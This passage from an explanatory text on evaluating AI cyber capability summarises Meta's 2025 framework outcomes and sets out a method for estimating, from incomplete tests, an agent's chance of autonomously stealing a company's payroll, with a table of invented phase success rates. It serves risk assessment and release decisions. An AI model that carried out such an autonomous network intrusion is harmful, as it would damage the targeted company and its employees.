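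Meta's 2025 framework, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, starts from outcomes. The first is the end-to-end automated compromise of a corporate network that follows security best practices. In the threat scenario for this outcome, the AI chains together techniques such as getting in, moving between machines and copying data, and does so quickly or for much less than criminals charge. Excellent exploit development alone would not be enough. Meta has a separate outcome for finding and exploiting unknown flaws before defenders can fix them. A model's ability to bring about that outcome depends partly on how fast defenders work, so it could change even if the model stayed the same.

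Meta's first outcome is closer to the harm the wholesaler fears than OpenAI's first condition is, but the capability Meta links to it is much narrower: reliably completing complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level. A model's failure on these challenges would be some evidence that it couldn't carry out the whole attack alone, but success wouldn't show that it could, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's task and scenario scores illustrates.

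### Reaching a judgment with gaps in the evidence

An assessor can avoid hiding such gaps by working through these steps:

1. Describe the attacker, the target, the goal and the help the agent gets. "The model is dangerous" is too vague to test.
2. Choose the combining rule to fit the attack. Multiply steps that are all necessary, allow for alternative routes, and leave out steps the attacker can buy.
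3. Give every phase a range. An untested phase gets 0 to 1 unless there is other evidence about it.
4. Compare the result with complete runs. If they disagree, trust the complete runs more, provided the range resembles the target.
5. Estimate the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage separately, and name the source of each estimate.
6. State which missing test would narrow the result most, and what result would change the decision.

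Suppose the claim is that an agent working alone can steal the payroll from a company like the wholesaler. The figures are invented.

| Phase | Evidence | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the portal | Tests of this phase | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Get into the file server | Tests from a working foothold | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Copy the payroll | Tests from inside the file server | 0.80 | 0.95 |
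| Finish before defenders intervene | None | 0 | 1 |

The product would be between 24% and 53% without the last row, and is between 0% and 53% with it. The untested phase can lower the estimate but can't raise it, so the assessor can still report an upper limit for this route. Another route could make the overall chance higher.

If nobody monitors the company's network, the assessor might reasonably put the last row at 0.9 to 1, which gives a range of 22% to 53%. Suppose the agent also succeeds in 4 of 20 complete runs on a simulated network without defenders. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 44%. The two ranges overlap, but the complete runs also test planning, so the assessor should give them more weight.

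The written judgment could then state that the agent would probably succeed in 6% to 44% of attacks on unmonitored companies like the wholesaler, and that its success rate against companies with active defenders is unknown. It should name a test with defenders as the most urgent one and specify in advance what success rate in that test would lead the developer to delay the release.
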